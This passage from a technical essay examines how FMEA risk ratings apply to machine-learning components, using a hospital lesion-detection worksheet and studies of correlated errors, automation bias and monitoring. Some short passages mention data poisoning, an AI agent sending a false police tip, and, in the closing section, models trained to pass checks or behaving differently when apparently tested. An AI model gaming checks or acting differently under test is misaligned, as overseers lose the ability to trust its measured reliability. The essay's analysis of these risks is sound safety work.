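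The German car industry association (VDA) accepts part of this argument for software in general. Its *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), which covers AI models, warns that software lacks the reliable failure probabilities that hardware has. It recommends that an FMEA examine the software's intended functions rather than individual lines of code. Such an analysis still leaves out any state that nobody has specified or modelled. Zeller's Siemens slides, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, add that learned systems are hard to break down into blocks people can understand.

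A team can describe a failure without knowing its mechanism. The car industry's FMEA handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Campean and colleagues add "early" and adapt the list to AI components. They drop "degraded" and "excessive" for outputs that are categories, because a degraded label is a wrong label. The adapted list helps a team fill in the worksheet's failure-mode column, but not its cause column.

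### Equal scores, different failures

The best-known evidence that a cause listed on the worksheet may not determine the failure rate is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Models in the same group scored nearly equally on ordinary test data. In one group, which graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, the models' scores differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers called this problem underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data and test equally well, so which one the developers get depends on chance.

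Underspecification could affect row A of the lesion worksheet, the missed lesion. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the rare scanner supplies 5% of scans and that a tenth of those show a lesion. The developers train three versions of the model on the same data and change only the random numbers:

| Version | Lesions missed on the rare scanner | Misses as a share of all scans | O | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
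| 1 | 2% | 0.01% | 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.05% | 3 | 108 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.15% | 5 | 180 |

The worksheet lists the same cause for all three versions, that the scanner type was rare in the training data. But the third version's RPN is five times the first's. The misses change overall accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points, so an ordinary test would probably not reveal the difference.

Later work found that the problem varies in severity. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data, and found that models that did better on one usually did better on the other. The relationship was weaker for some datasets, including one of tissue images from different hospitals, so a medical team can't assume that it holds. Even where it does, it concerns average accuracy and not the rate of a particular kind of miss.

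The hospital can still test its own version on the rare scanner, which gives a rate without explaining it.

Models can also learn cues that nobody intended. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same systems and 0.815 on those from a third. They also showed that a model could tell which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. If pneumonia is much more common at one of them, the source of an X-ray helps predict the diagnosis, but only at those hospitals.

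To test this explanation, the researchers varied the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital system. Making the share in one system ten times that in the other improved the scores on X-rays from those two systems, but not on those from the third. The researchers did identify a cause in this case by changing the training data, but they had to suspect it first. A team filling in a worksheet before release would have had little reason to list "hospital of origin" as a cause of missed pneumonia.

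The lesion model could have a similar fault. Suppose the rare scanner prints its name in the corner of each image, and the few training scans from it came mostly from healthy patients. The model may then treat the printed name as a sign of health. Adding more scans from that scanner would not help if they also came mostly from healthy patients.

### Causes that interact

Separate rows work best when each cause produces its own failures. The team can then add the rates and expect that removing a cause will remove its share of the failures.

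Suppose instead that all the misses in row A involve small lesions, and that the model finds small lesions on other scanners and large ones on this scanner. Each miss then requires both the unfamiliar scanner and a small lesion. If the team gives each cause its own row with the full rate of 0.05%, the two rows will add up to twice the actual miss rate. If the team splits the rate between the rows, the team will expect removing one cause to prevent half the misses, when doing so would prevent all of them.

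The opposite can happen when either of two causes is enough to produce the failure. The model may miss small lesions on this scanner both because it was trained on too few examples and because the doctors who labelled those examples overlooked small lesions. More scans with the same labelling errors would then prevent few or no misses, so giving the extra data full credit in the row would be wrong.

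Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that data with little harmful effect alone can become harmful when combined with other data. A team that examined each source separately could give every one a low occurrence score and still end up with an unsafe model.

A machine-learning component can contribute to an accident even when its output is accurate by its own standard. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Denney and Pai, includes such outputs in its classification of the ways learned components contribute to hazards. Gupta (2020) retells one of its examples in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*. By convention, two aircraft on a collision course both turn right. An automated system that learned its own rule might turn left, because that avoids most approaching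 objects. If the other aircraft has a human pilot who follows the convention, the two collide. The collision results from the combination of the learned rule and the pilot's training, so a worksheet that covers only the model has no natural row for it. Methods that start from the whole system handle such cases better.

### Remedies that reach too few cases

After an action, the team rates the row again. It can lower O for the fatigued bracket because it understands how stress causes cracks, and the same reasoning applies to every bracket of that design. For a learned component, the usual action is more training, and its effect may not extend far beyond the examples used.

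In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) reports that training meant to make language models behave well "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude, for example, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A good result on scenarios that resemble the training examples is therefore weak grounds for lowering the occurrence score (O) across all uses.

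The action for row A was to add scans from the rare scanner to the training data. Suppose the added scans all show the chest, but only a fifth of the lesions scanned on this scanner are in the chest. After retraining, the model misses 1% of the chest lesions but still misses 10% of the others. It then misses 8.2% of all lesions on this scanner, which is 0.041% of all scans, so O stays at 3. A team that tested only chest scans would assume a rate of 0.005%, give the row an O of 1 and cut the RPN from 108 to 36.

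The team can check for this without a theory of the model by holding back whole categories of scan from training and seeing whether the improvement extends to them. But without a known mechanism, the team has no principled way to choose which categories to test.

### Why a second model may miss the same lesions

Another common remedy is to add a second component that works when the first fails. If two models each miss 10% of the lesions on the rare scanner and their errors are independent, both miss a given lesion 1% of the time. Missed lesions fall from 0.05% to 0.005% of all scans, which lowers O from 3 to 1.

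Independence is unlikely even if two companies develop the models separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out why for conventional programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let h(x) be the probability that a program developed in a certain way fails on input x, and let p be the average of h(x) over all inputs. If two teams develop programs independently in this way, the probability that both fail on the same input is

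P(both fail) = p² + Var(h)

Var(h), the variance of h, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The probability equals p² only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of the lesions on the rare scanner are easy and 10% are hard, and a model has a 1% chance of missing each easy lesion and a 91% chance of missing each hard one. The average miss rate is still 10%, but two models miss the same lesion 8.3% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. These shared misses occur in about 0.041% of all scans, so adding the second model leaves O at 3 on the worksheet.

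Shared training data increases this variation in difficulty. If both companies used the same public collection of scans, both models had few training examples of the same kinds of lesion, and any labelling errors in the collection affected both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

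For this kind of problem, VDA recommends common cause analysis, a search for anything that could make supposedly independent functions fail together. The search covers the electronics, the software architecture, the development process and the tools. Two lesion models, for example, might share an image-import program, a software library, training scans or a labelling tool. VDA considers the method useful for checking whether a backup works, but warns that it takes a lot of time and becomes partly subjective when nobody has documented all the dependencies.

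A second model is more useful if it has difficulty with different cases from the first. A model trained mainly on scans from the rare scanner might do worse overall but still find most of the lesions the first model misses. The hospital can measure the benefit by collecting lesions that the first model missed and counting how many the second one finds.

### Rating the development process

The most developed reply to the argument from unknown mechanisms is to rate how a model is made, which engineers do understand. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as the product of a manufacturing process. The method, from the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, is a process FMEA that covers collecting data, training the model and putting it into use. A team can ask whether somebody checked the data for corrupt files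 without knowing how the finished model recognizes a lesion.

The method divides development into eleven steps, and a free template comes with failures, causes and safeguards already filled in for each. Schmitt and colleagues list several for each step, including these:

| Step | Possible failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Developers ask for incomplete data | Define the problem clearly |
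| 2. Collect data | The data cover too few situations | Sample widely, including rare cases |
| 3. Ingest data | Imported data have gaps or errors | Automate the import |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data mislead training | Check the format of the data |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardize data cleaning |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely or too loosely | Compare results across subsets of the data |
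| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs reduce accuracy | Remove them |
| 8. Analyze model | One measure gives an incomplete picture | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Operators can't undo a bad release | Keep a way back to an earlier version |
| 10. Validate model | The test data depend on the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift |

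An example row for the fifth step shows how the template works. It uses guide words, which are short prompts that help a team think of ways a step could go wrong.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases |
| Current best practice | Standardized data-cleaning procedures |
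| S, O, D and RPN | The team's own ratings |

Causes in this template are things people did or failed to do, so a team can identify and often correct them. But some of the suggested safeguards are weaker than they look. For poorly chosen input features, the template lists documenting changes to the data. This may help developers trace a mistake later, but it doesn't prevent one, so it is not a reason to lower the occurrence score, O.

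*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds two stages to the method. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before development begins. "Step 5" covers constructing the correct answers the model learns from, or the reward signal if it learns by trial and error.

The stage for correct answers is useful because it covers labelling errors, which teams can overlook. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a recorded presentation of the 2025 version, a panellist observed that teams often respond to a failure by planning to improve the training data, when the fault may be systematic labelling errors. In row A, the hospital blames the shortage of scans from one scanner. If doctors had mislabelled the scans it did have, a review of the labelling step might reveal this, and the hospital could correct the labels before paying for more scans.

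### What the process ratings count

In the 2025 version, severity, occurrence, detection and the RPN work as they do in an ordinary process FMEA. But occurrence has a clear meaning in a factory because the process runs many times. If a machine drills a million holes and misplaces ten, the rate is one in 100,000. Developers may run a training pipeline only once for each version of a model, and one mistake affects every scan that the model processes.

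A conventional scoring guide, *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, reserves the lowest occurrence rating for "No failures ever" in "almost identical processes", and equates it with one failure in a million. A team that retrained its model every week would need about 19,000 years to complete a million runs. The team would also have to decide which earlier projects were almost identical, even though D'Amour and colleagues got different behaviour from pipelines that differed only in their random numbers.

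The unit used to count occurrence can greatly change the rating. Suppose one medical imaging project in five fails to collect enough scans from some type of scanner that its users have. Counted per project, the failure rate is 20%, an O of 10 on the TG-100 scale. Counted per scan, the resulting misses in row A occur in 0.05% of scans, an O of 3. With S at 9 and D at 4, the RPN is 360 per project or 108 per scan. Both figures measure something real, but the ranking is meaningless if a worksheet mixes the two units.

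The units also have to match when the results feed into a larger analysis. According to Torc, a lower-level FMEA takes its severity ratings from the FMEA of the whole system and supplies occurrence ratings to it. If the system FMEA measures occurrence in failures per scan, it can't use a rating based on counts of development projects.

*The ML FMEA in Action* introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria designed for machine learning, because the traditional ones were ambiguous when teams applied them to development work. Such criteria can make ratings more consistent, for example by describing the evidence a team needs before it gives a step a low occurrence rating. But the team still can't derive a failure rate per scan from the quality of a step without data that link the two.

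### What a good process proves about frequency

Schmitt told an online audience that "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". This is plausible as a general tendency, because a team that checks its labels, samples widely and keeps its test data separate should make fewer bad models than one that does none of these.

A score for process quality is much weaker as evidence of how often a component will fail. The three versions of the lesion model came from the same process, yet their rates of missed lesions differed by a factor of 15. Even with a perfect score on every step, the hospital would not know which version it had. The template's prompts about unrepresentative data might help a team think of an unintended cue, such as the scanner's printed name, but they do not guarantee it.

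The method's developers don't offer it as a complete answer. The panel described it as one tool among many and no "silver bullet", and said a formal hazard analysis has to come first. That analysis determines how strict the safeguards need to be. One panelist gave the example of a safety goal that allows ten failures in a billion hours, from which a team would have to derive measurable targets for its data. The FMEA doesn't supply those targets or show that a model meets them.

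Process evidence is most useful for making test results believable. If scans from the same patients appear in both the training and test data, the measured miss rate will probably be too low, and adding more test scans of the same kind won't correct it. A documented check that no patient's scans are in both sets removes that doubt. The panel proposed a similar split for autonomous vehicles, in which tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads support one part of the safety argument and the development process supports another.

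A sound process could also support the initial confidence that conservative Bayesian methods require before testing starts. But justifying a figure such as 90% would require following many models made under such a process and counting how many met their failure limits. In 2025, Schmitt and colleagues left demonstrating the method's benefits to future work. The 2026 paper illustrates the benefits of its two new stages with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, but these examples do not provide such a count.

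### Causes found inside a model

Researchers can now identify some mechanisms inside models, which weakens the claim that the causes of failures are unknown. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how internal features of one of Anthropic's language models influence each other and its answers. It describes one mechanism that helps explain why the model sometimes invents facts about people. A group of features makes the model decline questions about people by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. If a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person, the suppression can still occur, and the model then makes up an answer.

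The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating the features for familiar names. The model then invented facts about a person it had previously declined to discuss. This finding is close to what an FMEA row needs, since it identifies a cause, separates it from others and suggests what to change.

The causal explanation doesn't give a frequency for the failure, because the occurrence score (O) also depends on how often users ask about people whose names the model recognizes but about whom it has little other information. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

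For the lesion model, a simpler experiment might be enough. If the hospital suspects that the scanner's name printed on the scans causes misses, it can cover the name and run the missed scans again. Suppose the model missed five lesions in 10,000 scans and finds four of them with the name covered. The printed name then accounts for misses on about 0.04% of scans, and the team can give it its own row with an O of 3. The remaining miss, at 0.01%, would go in another row with an O of 1 and no known cause. Both rates are very uncertain because they are based on only five misses. Before covering the name on every scan, the hospital would have to rerun the scans that the model got right, in case the model finds some lesions only when the name is visible.

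## What a detection rating measures for a learned component

Whatever causes the model to miss a lesion, the patient is harmed only if the radiologist misses it too. In the hospital's worksheet, row A has a detection rating (D) of 4, which on the TG-100 scale means that 1 in 100 of the model's misses gets past the radiologist. The team estimated this figure rather than measuring it. To measure it, they would first have to define detection, because the word has several meanings in FMEA worksheets.

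### Before release, before use or after harm

A test can expose a weakness before developers release the model. A radiologist or an alarm can catch a wrong output before anyone acts on it. Staff can also notice a failure after harm has begun, for example when a patient returns with advanced disease.

Some scales put all of these in one column. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* assigns a D of 1 when the system detects the failure and prevents harm automatically, and a 5 when detection depends partly on people or isn't always active. A 7 covers failures that people often notice only after a near miss or a dangerous situation, and an 8 covers failures that they tend to notice after an incident or damage. The low ratings mostly describe how reliable a control is, but 7 and 8 describe when it acts. An audit that finds every missed lesion six months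 late could therefore get a very good rating or a very bad one. The paper doesn't score D in its case study.

Timing can also affect the rating less explicitly. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?* lowered D by two points because the check ran weekly instead of monthly. More frequent checks find detectable faults sooner, but they don't help with kinds of fault the test can't reveal.

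The 2019 car industry handbook, by the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and Germany's VDA, keeps D for design and process FMEAs but adds a supplementary analysis, FMEA-MSR ("monitoring and system response"), to rate monitoring in use. According to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, this analysis replaces occurrence and detection with ratings for frequency (F) and monitoring (M). The team asks whether the system or its user will notice a failure during normal operation, and whether the response will prevent the effect or make it less severe. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) includes a similar supplement.

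*AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (Japanese Standards Association, 2020), an official list of corrections to the handbook, shows how much the detection rating (D) differs from the monitoring rating (M). In a design FMEA, a D of 7 means that the test method is new and unproven but is planned early enough for engineers to change the production tools before release. M depends on the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time a fault can last before it causes a hazardous event. If monitoring and response take longer than that, M is 10, the same as for a system with no monitoring.

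### The probability that a failure escapes

Row A comes from an in-use FMEA, so its D should describe the chance that a wrong output gets through. That chance is a conditional probability:

e = P(no control catches the failure in time | a failure of this mode has happened)

The detection rating D is the value that the scale assigns to e, the fraction of failures that go undetected. Multiplying e by the failure rate p gives the rate of undetected failures, which is 5 per million scans for row A.

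The condition matters because a control can work well on ordinary cases and badly on the ones where the model fails. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated using a model to rule out low-risk mammograms before anyone read them. They used 114,229 mammograms that radiologists had read without the model's help. At one threshold, the model would have ruled out 223 of the 864 scans from women with cancer.

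| Cancers | Number | Recalled by radiologists | Overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 641 | 575 (90%) | 10% |
| Ruled out by the model | 223 | 141 (63%) | 37% |
| All | 864 | 716 (83%) | 17% |

A hospital that took D from the radiologists' overall record would use 17%, which falls between an 8 and a 9 on the TG-100 scale. But the radiologists missed 37% of the cancers that the model missed, which is a 10. Cancers that are hard for the model to find are often hard for people too. These radiologists also did not see an all-clear from the model, and seeing one might have made them less careful.

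The value of e also depends on what the team counts as a failure. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a radiotherapy clinic that calculated ratings from its own quality-control records. The clinic calculated a D of 10 for wrong or inaccurate outlines of organs, while a published expert panel had given a 5. The clinic had recorded every flaw, including a missing slice in a structure that the beam never touched, whereas the panel was thinking of errors that could harm the patient. A team that wants to know how often dangerous errors escape has to exclude trivial ones from its counts of both failures and escapes.

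### Why a wrong answer looks normal

A failing bearing usually gets hot or noisy, and a conventional program that fails often stops with an error message. The file-format fault in row C produces such a message, which is why its D is only 2. But when the model misses a lesion, it outputs an unmarked scan, as it correctly does for a healthy patient, and a false alarm looks the same as a true one.

A typical classifier has a fixed list of possible answers and gives one of them for every input, including a blurred scan or a scan of the wrong organ, unless its developers add a way to reject inputs.

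Most models also produce a confidence score, but it comes from the same calculation as the answer. If the rare scanner makes a lesion look like healthy tissue to the model, its score for "healthy" will be high. Ranjith writes that a traditional FMEA misses failures such as confident but badly wrong predictions on unusual anatomy and degraded images.

Language models create a similar problem for their users because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, fluent, confident wording plausibly makes people accept more errors, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

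### What automatic checks miss

The simplest automatic control is a confidence threshold, below which the system sends outputs to a person for review. Suppose the hospital reviews the least confident 5% of outputs, or 500 scans in 10,000. At the rate in row A, the model would miss five lesions in those 10,000 scans. If three of the misses are among the 500 reviewed scans, the other two escape. That is 40% of the misses, which gives a D of 10. The hospital could review 2,000 scans instead, but a miss with a confidence of 99% would still get through.

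A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how much a scan differs from the training data, so it can raise an alarm even when the model is confident. It might work well for the rare scanner. In the version of the example where that scanner supplies 5% of scans and 1% of its scans lead to a miss, flagging all its scans would catch all five misses in 10,000 scans. The detector would also flag 495 scans without such a miss, and a radiologist would still have to find the lesions. The detector raises no alarm if the scanner's images are unusual in a way it doesn't measure. It also doesn't help with misses on familiar scans, such as those caused by labelling errors in the training data.

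The hospital could also use a second model as a checker. In the earlier example of two lesion models with shared difficulties, each model missed 10% of the rare scanner's lesions, and 8.3% were missed by both. As a detection control, the second model fails to catch 83% of the first one's misses (8.3/10), which gives a D of 10. If the hospital had used the second model's 10% miss rate on all of these lesions instead, it would have assigned a D of 7.

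Models can be good at catching people's mistakes. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three programs for detecting bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 emergency examinations. Together, the programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of these, and only the programs found the other 8. But experts reviewed only the 385 examinations that at least one radiologist or program had marked as positive. If both radiologists and all three programs missed a bleed, the examination counted as negative, so we cannot calculate from this study how many bleeds everyone missed.

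### What human reviewers catch

Medical worksheets usually rely on a person as the last control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways that reliance on automation can defeat this control. People overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The first applies to row A, where the radiologist has to find a lesion without a prompt, and the second applies to row B, where the radiologist has to reject an incorrect prompt.

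*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a widely cited experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These figures don't transfer directly to a real tool, because the suggestions were simulated and the 30% error rate in the last 40 is much higher than a hospital would tolerate.

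Experience helps more in some cases than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test of nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the same scans came with false AI findings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. For false alarms like those in row B, D may therefore depend on how experienced the person on duty is.

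*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice given to doctors, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried, so the "AI" label may not be the main problem.

Several recent studies report enough detail to calculate how many errors went undetected. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check first readings of mammograms made by either an AI or another radiologist (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists saw an AI's prediction while diagnosing tissue samples. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) planted errors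 in automated radiotherapy plans and asked five physicists to review them (*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*).

| Study | What reviewers had to catch | Escaped | D (TG-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sossavi and colleagues | 52 first readings that missed a cancer | 62% | 10 |
| Sossavi and colleagues | 394 first readings with a false alarm | 51% | 10 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 120 wrong AI predictions | 78% | 10 |
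| Court and colleagues | Wrong doses entered by a user | 20% | 9 |
| Court and colleagues | Wrong safety margins entered by a user | 40% | 10 |

None of these studies measures row A directly. Sossavi and colleagues combined AI and human first readers in these counts. They found that second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong AI opinion than a wrong human one, though mainly when the opinion was a false alarm. Court and colleagues planted user errors, not model errors. Still, no study found a figure close to the 1% that the hospital assumed.

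In the lung trial, pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93 of the 120 cases. In 81 of those, they had also been wrong without the AI, so they switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12. That is reassuring about automation bias, but the detection rating D has to include all 93 cases, because the pathologists didn't catch the AI's error in any of them.

Many published percentages use a different denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so 7% understates the share of wrong advice that people accepted, and using it as e would make the control look better than it was. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians over-relied on wrong outputs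 in 49 cases, or 23.9%. That figure is an escape rate only if the other 76.1% were also wrong outputs.

An average can also hide differences between reviewers. Two of the physicists in the study by Court and colleagues never commented on the safety margins, so they missed every error in them. The other three caught every margin error but also rejected between 37% and 87% of the correct margins. A reviewer who rejects nearly everything gets a low D, but colleagues have little reason to act on the rejections. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, an earlier study by Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, included one approval step that caught no errors because the staff who performed it had no training in checking outlines.

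The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI that left a scan unmarked has to find, mark and describe the lesion, while accepting the result may take one click.

### Checking the radiologist on row A

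A detection rating (D) of 4 means that the radiologist overlooks about 1% of the model's misses. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that this rate is no higher than 1% takes about 300 known misses, and the radiologist must catch all of them. If the radiologist overlooks one, the team needs about 470 in total. Even a radiologist whose true rate is 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

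At the rate in row A, a hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year has about 10 such misses a year, so waiting for real cases would take decades:

| D to support | Escape rate to rule out | Known misses, all caught | Years at 10 misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 6 | 5% | 60 | 6 |
| 5 | 2% | 150 | 15 |
| 4 | 1% | 300 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 600 | 60 |

The rarer a failure is, the fewer cases there are for testing the control that guards against it. If the developers made the misses ten times rarer, the 30 years would become 300.

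The hospital also has to find real misses before it can count them. If it learns of a miss only when the radiologist catches it, its records will show a catch rate of 100% however many lesions the radiologist overlooks. It needs an independent way to find the rest, such as following up patients or having another doctor reread a sample of scans.

The hospital could instead plant failures by taking scans with confirmed lesions, removing the model's marks, and mixing the scans into the radiologist's normal work. Somebody would have to restore the marks before a report on a real patient left the department. This could produce 300 known misses within a year, but the planted cases might be too easy. In the mammogram data from Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists recalled 90% of the cancers that the model kept and 63% of those it ruled out. Removing marks from lesions the model had found would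 test the radiologist on the first group, so the test should use lesions the model missed, perhaps from several hospitals.

Planting failures also makes them more frequent. With 300 planted misses in 20,000 scans, the radiologist would see planted misses 30 times as often as real ones and might start looking harder. The measured escape rate would then be lower than the rate in ordinary work. In the study by Court and colleagues, one physicist who had previously ignored margins began to flag them after the physicists heard about the wrong margins.

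Suppose the test shows that the radiologist catches 80% of the misses. Then e is 20% and D rises from 4 to about 9. Row A's RPN a little more than doubles, from 108 to 243, but undetected misses rise twentyfold, from 5 to 100 per million scans. The expected loss also rises twentyfold, from $500,000 to $10 million on the costs assumed earlier.

### Alarms that carry no information

An automated monitor can raise many alarms without detecting the failure it is meant to catch. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on an AI agent system that audits company documents in several steps. They created document bundles for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of these, they ran the system on a clean version and on a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier. The other 20 had only a clean version,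 for a total of 220 runs.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern was the same in runs with planted errors as in clean runs. The system had two known faults. It treated every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. One monitor therefore reported about 46 problems in every run, including the clean ones. Another reported exactly one problem per run because hidden files had doubled the expected number of documents.

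An alarm that is equally likely with and without an error is no evidence of one, so these monitors can't be credited with catching all 100 planted errors just because every run had at least one alarm. A team rating D for an automated monitor therefore has to record how often it goes off when nothing is wrong as well as after a failure. Boston and colleagues also sorted the findings by severity, which left people fewer to read but couldn't recover errors that had left no trace in the findings.

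The result applies to a system in an early state. Boston and colleagues expect complete masking only when a fault acts the same way on every input. If a fault affected only long documents, for instance, the monitors might still detect errors in short ones. The researchers also expect the monitors to become more useful once developers repair the faults, but they haven't tested this.

### How late is too late

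A control can find a failure too late. Suppose an AI agent sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, and its developer discovers this two months later. Detectives could have acted on the tip long before then.

This case counts as an escape under the definition used here, because the control did not work in time to prevent harm. It would count as a successful detection if D meant the chance that nobody ever discovers the failure. In the handbook's terms, M would be 10 if a false tip can mislead an investigation in less than two months.

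The time available depends on the failure. A car's monitoring system may have a fraction of a second to respond to a braking fault. For a slow-growing lesion, a second reading a week later may still be in time, so a hospital can sensibly count weekly rereading as a control for row A, but not an annual audit, which might find the lesion only after it has spread.

Delay also determines how many failures build up when one cause affects many cases. At the second hospital in the earlier example, the model missed lesions on 4% of all scans because of the scanner it often misread. At 20,000 scans a year, the model would miss lesions on about 15 scans if the hospital noticed the problem after a week, and about 133 if it noticed after two months. Detection is equally certain in both cases, so a D based only on the probability of detection would be the same. The worksheet could record the delay in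 its own column, next to the time available before harm.

### Should AI failures score 6 to 10?

Ranjith advises teams to base detection scores on live monitoring, feedback from clinicians and fallback procedures, and says that these scores are typically between 6 and 10 for AI because its failures are often silent. The article gives no measurements to support this range, which corresponds to escape rates from 5% to more than 20% on the TG-100 scale.

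The studies of human review support the direction of this advice, since nearly all the escape rates calculated from them would score a 10. If anything, a 6 looks optimistic for a radiologist who has no prompt. The range does not suit every row, though, because hardly any radiologist would accept an output that marks half of a healthy lung as a lesion.

Giving all silent failures the same high detection score also does little to rank them. With a D of 6 for both, the missed lesion scores 162 and the false alarm 168. With a D of 10, they score 270 and 280. At either rating, both rows exceed the threshold of 125 and the false alarm ranks first.

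Detection can also improve substantially without changing a rating at the top of the scale. If the hospital added a control that reduced the escape rate from 78% to 25%, it would catch about two-thirds of the failures that now go undetected, but D would stay at 10.

Ranjith's range makes most sense as a starting point that a team can adjust with evidence. The hospital could start row A's D at 10 and lower it to 6 after the radiologist caught all 60 realistic misses. The evidence to keep row C's D at 2 is much easier to gather, because a program could generate 1,500 faulty files and check in an afternoon whether each one triggers the error message.

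## Detection controls that can be gamed

Every detection rating assumes that failures don't change in response to the control. This assumption is safe for corrupt files and cracked bearings. A file-format fault is the same whether or not anybody checks for it, so if all 1,500 faulty test files trigger the error message, the hospital can expect next month's faulty files to trigger it too. The assumption can fail when a person benefits from getting past the check or a training process rewards it, and the control then catches fewer failures than it did when the team measured it.

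### What the rating takes for granted

Suppose failures come in several kinds. Kind j occurs at rate pⱼ, and the control misses a fraction eⱼ of those failures. The fraction of all failures that escape is then

e = Σ pⱼeⱼ / Σ pⱼ

D therefore depends on the mix of failures as well as the quality of the control. Even if a control catches each kind of failure as well as before, e can rise because more of the failures are of a kind it tends to miss. Radiologists who overlook the same difficult cancers as a model also have a high e, but a team can measure that overlap once and use the result for some time. If the control itself changes the mix, the measurement goes out of date.

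This can happen in at least three ways, and a fourth corrupts the rating directly:

- An outsider chooses inputs that the check tends to miss.
- Training rewards a model for outputs that pass the check.
- A product behaves differently when it appears to be under test.
- The FMEA team adjusts its ratings to stay below the action threshold.

### Outsiders who know the check

An attacker who chooses the inputs can raise both the occurrence rate and the escape rate. Suppose a bank reviews payments by a fixed rule that catches 90% of accidental overpayments, which gives a D of 7 on the TG-100 scale. A fraudster who learns the rule can stick to payments it doesn't cover, and nearly all of them will get through.

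The bank could instead pick 20% of payments at random and review those thoroughly. This would catch only 20% of the accidental overpayments, so its D would be 10. But a fraudster who knows the procedure would still lose one payment in five. Because random review is worse at catching mistakes but better at catching fraud, accidental overpayments and fraud need separate rows, each with its own detection rating.

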